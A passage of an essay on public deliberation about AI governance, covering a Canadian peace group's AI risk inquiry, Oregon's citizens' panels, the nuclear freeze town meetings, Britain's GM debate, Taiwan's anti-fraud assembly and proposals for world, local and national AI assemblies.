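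| 115–120 | The moderator reads out the scores and records any minority view. | Members leave with an accurate account of how far they agreed. |

If four of the twelve participants are women, it is probably better to put two in each of two small groups than to spread them so that two of them are each the only woman in a group. The Finnish groups each had a trained moderator. An organiser with only one moderator should ask a member of each small group to watch the time and invite quieter people to speak, though this is a weaker version of what the researchers tested.

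Under the plan, participants don't estimate how likely a disaster is, because members of the public forecast badly. The group reports scores and reasons instead of announcing a winner, because among twelve people, one person changing their mind can turn a seven-to-five vote into a tie.

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, and its parts come from studies of immigration, languages, pay and the Eiffel Tower. An organiser could test the opening private notes by running the session twice with similar people, once with the notes and once without, and comparing how many different facts came up. If a session runs late, the guests' time is the easiest to cut, provided the briefing is balanced. The final private scores take seven minutes and should stay, because without them the organiser would have to judge by the loudest voices.

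## A worked example: one peace group's inquiry into AI risk

In the autumn of 2025 Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, held an inquiry into AI risk for its own supporters. It tried much of what advocates of forums recommend, on a small scale. The group published its plan, the final recommendations and a lightly edited transcript of the last session, so anyone can compare what members said with what the organisers published in their name.

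### Recruitment and preparation

The group announced the plan on 8 October in *Preparing for AI’s Dangers?* (2025), published in its quarterly, Peace Magazine. Applicants had twelve days to register. They needed good English and a paid subscription to the group's newsletter, but no expertise. The organisers hoped for varied backgrounds and views, yet they told readers, "If you aren't worrying, you haven't been paying attention", and compared humanity's prospects to those of ants in the path of a new road. People who thought the danger was exaggerated had little reason to join, so self-selection was probably stronger than at an open library event.

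Members met on Zoom for an hour at noon Toronto time on five consecutive Wednesdays. The first four meetings were private, and the organisers recorded the fifth for the public. Including about an hour and a half of preparation for each private meeting, the total commitment was 11 or 12 hours.

| Date | Subject | One of the set questions | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The economy | Should governments plan for massive job losses or wait and see? | Three texts by economists, a video on China |
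| 5 November | Disinformation | Who should be liable for harm from deepfakes? | Two videos |
| 12 November | Rogue AI | What could keep superintelligent AI under control? | Two short videos, an article, a longer video |
| 19 November | Regulation | Should the UN or a new body control AI? | A podcast, two articles, a video |
| 26 November | Recommendations | Which proposals should go into the final document? | None |

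Most of the preparation came from the group's own video forums. In the three weeks for which the plan gives every running time, they account for 242 of 325 minutes. One of the videos on deepfakes featured Leon Kosals, who then joined the inquiry as a member, so he in effect helped assess evidence he had supplied.

The economics reading was reasonably balanced, since it included Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to have modest economic effects. The list on rogue AI was unbalanced because it included no researcher known for thinking the danger exaggerated. It featured Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent AI researchers who warn that people may lose control of AI, and an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down.

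Fifteen people registered, and eight took part in the last session. The transcript, Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), introduces three Russian expatriates: Kosals, a professor in Canada; Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter; and Konstantin Samoilov, an energy executive. The others were Brian von Herzen, an Australian climate scientist; Nitin Sonawane, an Indian electrical engineer who has walked through 51 countries to promote peace; Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar of violent video games; and Bill Leikam and Marilyn Krieger, two Californians who work with wildlife. Metta Spencer, a sociologist and the group's president, chaired.

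### Nods and dissent

Spencer first asked whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity. After four members had answered, she remarked on "a lot of faces nodding" and suggested that everyone absolutely agreed. The other four then spoke. Krieger thought the harm would depend on how people design and use AI, and Spencer called Krieger "the only dissenting voice". Krieger replied, "I'm not dissenting. No, not at all."

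Spencer then stated the dispute more precisely, asking whether the present design of AI inherently leads towards loss of control. Krieger said that it didn't, and von Herzen agreed. Spencer nevertheless declared a consensus on the first question. The group did agree on the mild claim that AI could be a serious threat, but at least two members had just rejected the stronger claim about loss of control.

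The session doesn't look much like groupthink by the diagnostic for group errors. Krieger kept to the same position after Spencer's remark, and Dyson and von Herzen argued with each other throughout. When Spencer asked whether tech companies should face constraints, she invited unsure members to shrug, then admitted that she had no clear evidence of agreement. A cascade on the first question is still possible, because nobody had written down an answer before hearing the others.

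Von Herzen and Dyson took about half of the members' turns, while Leikam spoke three times. Leikam once sided with "Brian and Marilyn" on putting AI in the hands of the people. Marilyn Krieger then said that she saw problems with that and agreed with Dyson. Leikam was the second person to misread her within an hour and a half.

### The subject that a member added

None of the published questions concerned energy or water. Near the end of the last session, Spencer asked about AI agents that make irreversible decisions. Dyson said that data centres were already interfering with people's basic needs for energy and water, and that the group hadn't discussed this. Spencer said she should have included it under the economy.

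Dyson could raise an issue the organisers had overlooked because nobody stopped members from departing from the set question. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) made the point the first of its nine recommendations, calling for legal precautions and for renewable energy wherever possible. This is the inquiry's best evidence that a mixed group can improve on its organisers' agenda.

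Samoilov had worked in the energy industry and Sonawane was an electrical engineer, but nobody asked either of them about data centres, and the next speaker changed the subject.

### From the discussion to the final text

The plan was for the last session to adopt a list of recommendations and for a committee to polish it. The session ran 25 minutes over without adopting one, so Spencer proposed a committee to "distill" the recommendations instead. That gave the committee much more say over the content. The committee's text opens with "we recommend by consensus", though the published record contains no vote on it and doesn't show whether the seven registrants who missed the session approved it.

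| Subject | Positions in the last session | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Sonawane for, Kosals for experiments; Samoilov, Prokhorenko and Krieger against; Dyson torn | Absent |
| Retraining | Von Herzen, Samoilov and Krieger for; Sonawane doubtful | Absent |
| Open weights | Von Herzen for; Dyson and Krieger wary of access without restrictions | Both sides recorded |
| A pause in AI development | Dyson and Sonawane for, Prokhorenko inclined to it; Samoilov against, von Herzen doubtful; Krieger unsure | Ideal but "unrealistic" |
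| EU regulation | Dyson wanted to build on it; Kosals found it too detailed and preferred a few red lines | More stringent rules needed |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model independently. The committee handled its dispute over open weights well, giving both sides' reasons in a few lines. Some members favoured open weights because they spread control, while others feared that individuals could use them to make dangerous viruses.

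On jobs, by contrast, the committee wrote only that society should address the economic effects of unemployment "as they arise". In effect, this favours waiting over planning now, though no member had argued for waiting. The committee also left out Sonawane's point that retraining everyone would be very complicated in Africa, India and other Asian countries, which is the kind of consideration that organisers hope to hear from an international group.

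Members discussed a pause less fully than the final text suggests. Spencer had left it off her list because she thought many of its advocates had given up hope. She raised it as an afterthought, first as a pause on AGI (AI that can match people at most tasks) and then as a halt to all AI development, so the six members who gave a view may have answered different questions.

Their main practical objection also weakened during the discussion. Prokhorenko doubted that everyone would observe a pause, and cited von Herzen's earlier remark that AI development is much harder to detect than nuclear weapons work. A few minutes later, von Herzen said satellites could detect heat from buildings that use gigawatts of power to train AI. If so, outsiders could at least monitor the largest projects. Spencer didn't ask whether this changed anyone's mind.

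The committee wrote that a pause would be ideal but was unrealistic "for practical and economic reasons". Neither Samoilov nor Dyson had taken that position. Samoilov had called a pause useless, and Dyson had said that the group's recommendations couldn't be carried out without one. Members may have said more about a pause in the private session on rogue AI, but none of the session's published questions mentioned one. The group had earlier considered giving the subject a whole month. Peace Magazine's *Deliberate with Project Save the World* (2025) lists a one-year halt to AI production among possible topics.

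Spencer, the chair, described a proposal for a global citizens' assembly of 300 or 400 people, drawn by lottery from all of humanity, whose approval companies would need before introducing a threatening AI system. She added that as moderator she should not put it forward herself. Four members supported it almost at once, and citizens' assemblies appear in four of the nine recommendations. Dyson asked who would organise the assembly and Prokhorenko wanted its members to rotate, but nobody asked how the assembly would make companies or governments obey.

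Spencer also said she hadn't heard anybody propose such an assembly. Her idea of a veto over companies may have been new, but Davies (2024), in *OpenGovHub discussion*, had already announced a meeting in Washington to consider five practical proposals for global citizen deliberation on AI. The inquiry could have worked from those proposals.

Other parts of the text received little or no scrutiny in the last session. Von Herzen told members that day about Taiwan's use of citizens' assemblies against deepfakes, apparently the first they had heard of it, and the committee made it the main example in a recommendation. The committee also suggested that the International Court of Justice could authorise the monitoring and enforcement of AI rules, though nobody had mentioned this idea. An international lawyer could have told the committee that the court settles disputes between states and gives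 legal opinions, but doesn't inspect companies.

### Diversity and selection

The announcement told applicants that the more diverse a group is, the more likely it is to reach good decisions, and added, "Yes, there's research to prove that's so," but named no study. Pooled research on working teams doesn't support the claim as a general rule. Diversity helps under certain conditions, and the inquiry met only some of them.

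The question was complex, and members came from different countries and occupations, so they probably brought different knowledge. But they all prepared from the same list, mostly videos from one organisation, which tends to make people's errors alike. They disagreed about remedies but not about whether AI was dangerous. They also wanted different things. Prokhorenko opposed a basic income partly because people need to feel needed, while Sonawane was concerned for people who can't retrain, and pooling their knowledge would not settle that disagreement. The last session also had no step for members to share what they knew from work. For example, AI translation directly affects interpreters, but nobody asked Prokhorenko about it.

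The organisers regretted that they couldn't choose members by lottery, though they thought the group "quite diverse". Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026) reports that participants had realised they couldn't find out the will of the people from a group of interested volunteers. It also recounts Fishkin telling Spencer that even France's climate assembly had sent 350,000 text messages to find 150 members. A small peace group could hardly have done better. The magazine still calls the inquiry a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, which is too generous for five or six hours of meetings.

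### Cheap improvements

The inquiry achieved a good deal for a volunteer effort of about twelve hours per person. Members prepared, disagreed openly and added a subject to the agenda, and the organisers published enough for critics to find its faults. The changes that would have helped most would have required no extra money.

First, the committee could have held a private ballot on the final text. It could have sent the nine recommendations to all fifteen registrants, asked for a yes, no or unsure on each with a one-line reason, and published the totals. This would have taken each person about ten minutes. It would have shown the split over a pause, given people a chance to notice that basic income was missing, and included those who missed the last session.

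The organisers could also have collected written opinions before the first reading and after the last meeting. Without these, nobody can tell whether the inquiry changed members' views or whether they already held them. The organisers' earlier plan for deliberation groups had asked each member for a 300-word opinion, but only at the end of the month. They could also have replaced one of their own videos with a talk by a sceptic such as Yann LeCun, and asked somebody else to chair the discussion of Spencer's assembly.

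The group's later inquiries used better procedures. In 2026 its members separately graded 20 proposals on climate change on a three-point scale (Peace Magazine, *Engineering the Earth*, 2026). In an inquiry on preventing war, which had a different facilitator, Jill Carr-Harris, members read out draft recommendations and voted on them (Peace Magazine, *How We Might Have Prevented Sudan's War*, 2026). They changed "authorize" to "recommend" in one draft after a member explained that the UN General Assembly can't authorize the action they wanted. The same check would have caught the mistake about the International Court of Justice.

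### Reach and later use

The recommendations came out in February 2026, and the organisers invited anyone to use them for lobbying. There is little sign that outsiders did. Better World Info, a website that collects peace resources, hosts a copy of the issue, Peace Magazine (2026), but the site's managers had a letter in it, so their interest is hardly independent.

The group had a suitable audience in the Canadian members of parliament who were studying the regulation of AI on 1 December 2025, five days after the last session (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025). It doesn't appear to have written to them. It could have asked whether Canada would back the international call for AI "red lines", which the inquiry endorsed as a starting point. More than 200 prominent figures had signed that call (AFP, *Scientists urge global AI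 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, 2025). Marcus's *AI red lines* quotes its request for an international agreement by the end of 2026. The inquiry's recommendations leave out this deadline, which would have given a lobbyist something definite to ask for.

The inquiry had more influence inside the group. Peace Magazine's *Project Save The World Study Group* (2026) offers the AI transcript as a sample of the group's deliberations and schedules a yearly inquiry on each of five subjects, with "Cyber and AI" in November and early December. According to Project Save the World's *Join Our Inquiry into War!* (2026), the war inquiry kept the five-week format and still required participants to be members or paying subscribers, at US$8 a month. Dyson took part in both inquiries.

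The argument over open weights also continued. In Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026), von Herzen wants rural communities to run their own models, while Spencer fears that a teenager could use one to design a lethal virus, and neither persuades the other. The same issue's *Table of content* (2026) lists an article on the campaign against polluting data centres, the subject Spencer had left off her list eight months earlier.

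## What reaches the public and decision-makers

Hardly anyone outside the peace group seems to have used its recommendations. Other forums face the same difficulty, because even a citizens' assembly has few members. The case for forums therefore depends on its fifth premise, that the results reach people who were not present. This can happen in three ways: members talk to people they know, the press and civic networks pass on the conclusions, or officials act on them.

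### What would show that a result had travelled

| Route | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members talk to others | Members say they have told people | People who know a member have learned more than similar people who don't |
| Press and civic networks carry the result | Counts of articles or downloads | People who received the result at random know more than people who did not |
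| Officials act on it | A new policy matches a recommendation | The policy differs from what officials had planned before the forum met |

Organisers often cite a match between a forum's recommendation and a later policy, but the match alone is weak evidence that the forum influenced the policy. If a ministry had already drafted a ban when a panel recommended one, the ban would probably have come anyway.

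A study that looks only at decisions can also miss a forum's effects on how government works. *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020) reviewed 212 publications on the effects of mini-publics. Of these, 71 compared recommendations with decisions, 87 examined whether anyone had considered the recommendations, and only 13 dealt with lasting changes in how governments work. One of the 13 concerned six Canadian citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into people. Interviews ten years later showed that health officials had adopted new standards for public consultation after the juries and used them on other subjects.

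Most research on deliberative forums covers the forums themselves and their short-term effects on members. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, Van der Does and Jacquet (2023) found 60 studies, published from 1999 to 2018, of either long-term effects on members or any effects on people who did not take part. They called the evidence for most of these effects tentative because there was so little of it, though a few findings were consistent for both groups.

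### Oregon's statements to voters

The strongest evidence about people who did not take part in a forum comes from Oregon, where citizens often vote directly on proposed laws. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 20 to 24 voters, chosen by lottery to resemble the electorate, spent four or five days on one proposed law. Panellists questioned neutral experts and advocates on both sides, then wrote a one-page statement of the key facts and the best arguments for and against. The state printed the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

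The panellists also talked to friends and colleagues. In a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does, 2023), John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch describe interviews with members of the 2012 panels, about two years after they served. One recalled an argument in which a friend called him "a complete idiot" and later thanked him for explaining his side calmly. Another, a city councillor, kept urging his colleagues to "stay in learning mode". But panellists found it hard to convey what the week had been like. The interviewers also heard only the panellists' accounts of these conversations.

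If each of 24 panellists had a serious conversation with 25 people, they would reach only 600 people in a state with about two million registered voters. The pamphlet reached far more. In surveys of people who had already voted, 29 per cent said they had read a panel's statement in 2010, and 43 or 44 per cent said so in each election from 2012 to 2016. Some may have exaggerated, since people like to appear well informed.

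Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled experiments on 13 such reviews in Oregon and four other states. The researchers showed the statement to some voters, and nothing or the official guide to others, then asked everyone whether certain claims about the proposal were true. The pool included 10,872 voters and 82 claims. Readers gave correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than the 44 per cent in the comparison group. (The paper also puts readers at about 60 per cent, which doesn't fit its own 10-point gain.)

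Reading the statement helped on 12 of the 13 proposals, but results for individual claims were less consistent. Of the 69 claims with enough respondents to test separately, 21 showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests, and 48 showed no clear effect. Compared with the official guide alone, the statement added only about 6 points. A 2012 experiment that Democracy Fund describes also found that voters learned more from the statement than from the same amount of paid campaign arguments or official explanation.

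Democrats and Republicans learned about equally. People with more faith in public discussion learned somewhat more, which suggests part of the effect depends on trusting the panel. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) reanalysed the same experiments in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* and found that gains were fairly even across groups but slightly smaller for ethnic minorities and some income brackets. Neither prior knowledge nor faith in deliberation explained the difference.

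Gastil and Knobloch estimated that statements also changed votes. They multiplied the share of voters who had read a statement by the change in support it caused in an experiment.

| Proposal | Share who read a statement | Change in support among those shown it, in points | Estimated change in the whole vote | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prison sentences, 2010 | 29% | −26 | −7.5 | 57% |
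| Closing a corporate tax loophole, 2012 | 43% | −17 | −7.3 | 60% |
| Private casinos, 2012 | 43% | −13 | −5.6 | 39% |
| Labels on genetically modified food, 2014 | 44% | −1 | −0.4 | 49.5% |

Across all seven Oregon proposals, the estimated change averaged −4.6 points and was never positive. The calculation assumes that people who read the pamphlet at home react like people in a survey, and that readership was the same for every proposal that year. Only the food-label vote was close enough for a statement to have changed the result, and the measured effect there was small enough that it could easily be chance.

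A panel in Oregon voted 21 to 3 against a proposal on prison sentences after hearing about consequences that even the proposal's supporters had not fully considered. In *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*, Gastil (2017) reports that reading the panel's statement doubled the number of people leaning against the proposal; voters still passed it. Gastil isn't a neutral observer, since he proposed such panels in a book in 2000, but the experiments assigned people to conditions at random and the data are public.

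Oregon's legislature made the Citizens' Initiative Review permanent in 2011 but gave it no money. Private donors paid for panels until 2016, and no more had met by the time Gastil and Knobloch wrote their chapter. Even the best-tested way of sharing a small group's conclusions with a large public can therefore lapse without a budget.

An AI forum could use Oregon's method only where people are about to vote on something. It would suit local ballots on data centres well, and there were dozens of these ballots in 2026. People would have much less reason to read a statement about loss of control, because no vote on that is expected.

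### The nuclear freeze at New England town meetings

Campaigners against nuclear weapons also reached the public by putting the same question to many local meetings. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, hardly anyone noticed until voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed the idea that November by 59 to 41 per cent.

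Organisers of the nuclear freeze campaign wanted a way to talk about a subject that people found abstract and distant. One of them, who worked at a small peace centre, recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that the ballot question was "a marvelous tool for educating people" because it gave organisers a reason to hold house meetings and rallies. Campaigners then took freeze resolutions to organisations they belonged to, and to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

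In March 1982, most of Vermont's towns considered the nuclear freeze on the same day at their town meetings, where residents settle the town's budget and other business. Braun, reporting for the Burlington Free Press a year later, gave 178 of 195 towns in favour, while The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power* gives 160 of 192. By either count, more than four in five towns supported it.

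Turnout varied widely. The Burlington Free Press (1982) reported votes of 1,195 to 638 in Colchester and 43 to 2 in Pittsfield. Franklin rejected the freeze by 113 to 11 and Danville by 152 to 73, while Barton's voters decided not to vote on it. All 45 voters in Pittsfield could have spoken, but Colchester's 1,833 could not have had much of a discussion, and many probably just marked a ballot.

These meetings were partly deliberative at best, because campaigners wrote the question and nobody guaranteed balanced evidence. But residents came mainly for roads and schools, so people who cared about the subject didn't dominate, as they don't at a civic group's regular meeting. Unlike participants in an "AI Reality Check", residents could also reject the freeze, and in some towns they did.

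Because the towns voted on a single question, their results were easy to add up. Reporters could write that Vermont had voted for a freeze, and the news travelled around the world. Later that year, Time counted 257 New England town meetings and 31 city councils that had passed resolutions. A year after the vote, Braun found Vermont towns debating at least four different peace proposals, with mixed results and no comparable statewide verdict.

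In November 1982, voters in nine states faced similar questions, and only Arizona's voted no. *The Year of the Referendum* (1983), a set of White House papers from the Reagan Library, lists support of 74 per cent in Massachusetts, 57 in Michigan, 52 in California and 41 in Arizona.

Members of Congress were less willing to support an immediate freeze. In August, the House had voted to replace the call for one with a call for a freeze after deep cuts to equal levels, which was close to what President Reagan wanted (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The House passed a freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate blocked it, so the freeze never became national policy.

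Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits the campaign with pushing Reagan from refusing to negotiate into arms talks. The dates partly support this, since Reagan proposed cuts in long-range missiles on 9 May 1982, about ten weeks after the Vermont votes. But his officials had been negotiating with the Soviet Union over missiles in Europe since November 1981, amid huge protests there. The White House's response to the campaign is better evidence of its influence. *The SDI*, a study of the antinuclear movement, describes how the White House set up a group of officials from several departments in the spring of 1982 to counter the campaign's effect on public opinion.

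Local votes on AI could attract similar attention if many towns used the same wording. The nuclear freeze involved two governments, and satellites could count their missiles. AI proposals lack that advantage, so it is harder to write a one-sentence question that both a town meeting and a negotiator could use.

### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran it on a budget of about £500,000. After six large regional meetings in June, councils, churches, schools and other groups held their own. The board estimated that there were 675 meetings in six weeks. Around 20,000 people attended, and the board received about 37,000 completed questionnaires.

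The replies were overwhelmingly hostile. More than half of the people who filled in the form did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The board knew that people who came to such meetings might be unrepresentative of the public, so it also recruited 77 people with no involvement in the issue. They met twice in small groups, with two weeks in between to find out more for themselves. They started with milder views than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, their doubts grew, though they also became more willing to see some benefits, such as in medicine.

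Academic evaluators checked the result against a survey of about 1,400 people from the general population. A little over a third opposed GM food, around one in eight supported it, and the largest group were neither for nor against. The open meetings had therefore exaggerated the opposition, as expected when keen volunteers attend, but the organisers were right that more people opposed GM food than supported it.

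Timing weakened the debate more than turnout did. Scientists were running large field trials of how GM crops affected weeds and insects, but the results came out in October, after the board had reported. A parallel science review published its first report only after the meetings had ended. Participants therefore discussed the risks without the evidence the government had commissioned on them.

In March 2004 ministers agreed in principle to let farmers grow one GM maize but refused to let them grow GM beet and oilseed rape as they had in the trials. These decisions matched the trial results, in which the beet and rape had harmed wildlife more than ordinary crops did and the maize had harmed it less. The government attributed its case-by-case approach to both the debate and the science, but European law required decisions about particular crops to rest mainly on scientific evidence. The company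 that owned the maize abandoned it within weeks, saying the government's conditions made it uneconomic. No farmer in Britain grew a GM crop commercially in the next twenty years.

Campaigners could call this a victory, but it is unclear how much the debate contributed. Supermarkets had been removing GM ingredients since the late 1990s, and a company with few likely customers had little reason to fight. The debate did make it harder for ministers to say that the public had no objection. Its best feature was the recruited group of 77 people. Without them and the survey, nobody could have told how far the 37,000 questionnaires overstated the opposition. An AI organiser can copy this cheaply by adding a recruited group to a programme of open meetings and publishing both sets of results.

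### Taiwan's 2024 assembly on online fraud

Advocates of AI forums cite Taiwan most often as an example. By early 2024, fraudsters were running social media advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities to promote investments. Taiwan's digital ministry, headed by Audrey Tang, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a one-day online meeting on 23 March.

The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 mobile numbers picked at random. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and the ministry chose about 450 of them to match the population. They met by video in groups of about ten, where software managed the queue of speakers. They also questioned experts and answered a survey before and after. In size, length and method it was a deliberative poll, though the organisers called it an assembly.

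According to Tang, members wanted platforms to verify who had placed each advertisement and to share liability when someone lost money to an unverified one. One group suggested slowing the connections of platforms that ignored the rules. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers, disclose who paid, and remove scams soon after the authorities report them. A platform that fails to do so can be liable for victims' losses along with the fraudster. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about US$33,000) over advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them.

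The law resembles what members asked for, and legislators voted on it less than four months after the meeting. Its central idea predates the assembly, though supporters often present the law as the assembly's achievement. In 2023 legislators amended the law on investment advice so that platforms had to verify investment advertisers and could be jointly liable for losses. The 2024 law also covered telephone companies and banks, which were outside the meeting's subject. Ministers were under heavy pressure over fraud, so some law would almost certainly have passed even without the assembly.

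The meeting may still have helped to widen the duty from investment advertisements to advertising in general. It also gave ministers evidence that people across party lines supported strict rules, at a time when platforms could be expected to resist. Comparing the ministry's drafts from before 23 March with the final text would show whether the meeting helped to widen the duty. Until somebody publishes that comparison, it is fairer to credit the assembly with supporting and perhaps extending the policy than with creating it.

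Even so, the Taiwanese meeting probably had more effect than the company-sponsored forums or the American and Colombian consultations, partly because the ministry that convened it was also working on the policy. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, studied climate panels in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden and also stressed strong links to politics, political commitment and good communication. Such links make a forum less independent, because a ministry that is ready to act usually has conclusions it wants the forum to reach.

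Officials who ignore a panel's recommendations may lose public goodwill. In *Scaling Up*, a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, Germann and colleagues (2022) found that a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate to people who hadn't taken part, but mostly when the authorities honoured its recommendations. When the recommendations were overturned, it made no difference whether politicians or referendum voters had done so. An organiser who can't get officials to promise a serious reply should therefore hesitate to advertise a forum as a way to rebuild trust.

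### World assembly, UN talks or local power

Taiwan could pass its own law on advertisements, but no single government controls how fast companies develop the most capable AI. Advocates of public deliberation now disagree about the scale at which it should happen.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore is the theorist who used the Hong-Page theorem to defend democracy, and Tang is the former minister behind Taiwan's assembly. They wrote in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each said that frontier AI development needed to slow down. They argue that the companies can't simply agree to do so, because the United States and China each fear that the other will pull ahead.

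Their argument is based on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose a company values a slowdown that everyone joins at 4, racing at 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races at 0. If p is the probability that all its rivals slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so the company should do it only if p is above three-quarters. With five rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to slow down as promised, p is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the company races even though everyone would prefer the slowdown. If each rival were 98 per cent likely to slow down, p would be about 90 per cent and the company would slow down too.

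By this reasoning, nobody needs to force the companies, but each needs good evidence that the others are keeping their word. Both companies have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators the companies bring in, who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. They want a witness that all sides find credible and think a world assembly could be one.

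The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while everyone else slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice however much a company trusts its rivals. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which a witness doesn't solve. Landemore and Tang say the game is a stag hunt because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that the lead would be permanent, would assign different payoffs.

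A world assembly would also need evaluators to tell it whether a company was keeping its pace, so it could add public authority to their reports but not find anything they had missed. The format has a precedent in the 2021 global assembly on the climate crisis, in which 100 people drawn by lottery from around the world met online for some 68 hours. The assembly presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference and showed that such a group can work across languages and time zones. Governments did not have to respond, and there is little sign that the declaration changed the negotiations. In 2024, supporters hoped to launch a permanent version at a UN summit in New York, Democracy Without Borders reported.

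The Citizens' Track, a campaign whose interim secretariat is Connected by Data, would start with local meetings. Its white paper of July 2026, summarised in Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), asks the leaders of international AI talks to create "docking points", places in the official process where delegates commit to hear, consider and engage with what public deliberations around the world have concluded. It also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and the institutions that link them to the talks, and asks organisers to share good evidence and materials.

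The talks it refers to include the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that month, and an AI summit there in 2027. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that a UN panel of 40 scientists supplies the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Citizens' conclusions would show delegates how people in different countries weigh the risks against the benefits, which scientists can't supply.

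The best argument for this plan is that it can begin with groups that already meet and would give local people a reason to follow the global talks. It also avoids asking 100 people to speak for eight billion. Its weakness is that delegates can keep the promise by hearing and considering a recommendation, even if nothing changes. The local material is also at an early stage, since the events that Citizens' Track on AI announced for September 2026 were workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. If each assembly chose its own question, delegates would receive reports that, unlike the freeze votes, could not be added together.

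In 2020, Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane coined the term "AI localism" for the AI rules that cities and regions make. Its supporters object that a world assembly has no police, budget or courts, so its conclusions bind nobody. A city can refuse to buy a system, reject a building permit, or bar its own police from using facial recognition, as San Francisco did in 2019. Residents can question the officials who decide and vote them out. A town-hall forum of forty people may therefore have more effect on its council's use of AI than a world assembly has on anyone's.

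Localists can also argue that local governments have some influence over the pace of frontier AI, because companies train their models in data centres, which need permission to be built. The local votes of 2026 against data centres could in principle slow development, though a refused company can build in the next county or abroad. A town also can't inspect a model or sign a treaty. Local power suits questions about where and how people use AI, but it can do little about loss of control.

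In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a national council of 100 randomly selected Americans whose conclusions would have some force. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules an AI model should follow, from submissions by companies, researchers and the public. To qualify for federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of the three. Companies could decline, but few would give up the government as a customer. The council's power would last only as long as the government wanted it to. Experts in government and industry would write the materials used to train its members, so the council would need safeguards for balance.

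### Whether assemblies are too slow

Critics of all these plans can object that AI changes faster than assemblies can finish their work. The average citizens' assembly in Česnulaitytė's collection took 47 weeks, not counting the time to raise money and recruit members. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time, so a panel could end up reporting on the risks of a system that nobody uses anymore. Landemore, an advocate of such plans, accepts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that a full global process would take years and that there may not be time for it.

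One reply is to use assemblies only where slowness does little harm. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. Members don't have to diagnose an urgent incident, so time to think is an advantage. This is persuasive for values, which change much more slowly than software. It does mean giving assemblies no role in an emergency, as Chwalisz also recommends.

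Others reply that forums can be quick. Connected by Data organised the People's Panel in six weeks, and Taiwan's meeting took a day. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, says that panels can reconvene fast enough to match technological change. As evidence for panels more generally, it claims that the French government has put into policy more than 60 per cent of the 149 proposals from the climate convention of 2019 and 2020. That figure depends on counting proposals that officials weakened. The French news site Reporterre found in 2021 that the government had taken up only about a tenth of the 149 unchanged. Speed also reduces depth, as it did for World Wide Views.

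Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* proposes the fastest way to gather public feedback. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI chatbots every week, so companies could put the same question to all of them within days. This would be a very large opinion poll, in which a company writes the question and poses it through its own product. It could still help organisers find out what an assembly should discuss.

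The most practical answer is for a forum to decide the conditions for action before anyone needs them. Members could spend six months on a rule that if independent evaluators report that an AI agent has escaped a test environment, its developer must stop using it until the evaluators confirm a repair. When such a report arrived, the slow part, deciding what is unacceptable, would already be done. Frazier's council includes a version of this. Its members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, and a government agency could recall them if AI capabilities outgrew the documents they had chosen. Because they would already know the subject and one another, a second meeting could take days instead of months. Somebody with legal power over the developer would still have to enforce the rule.
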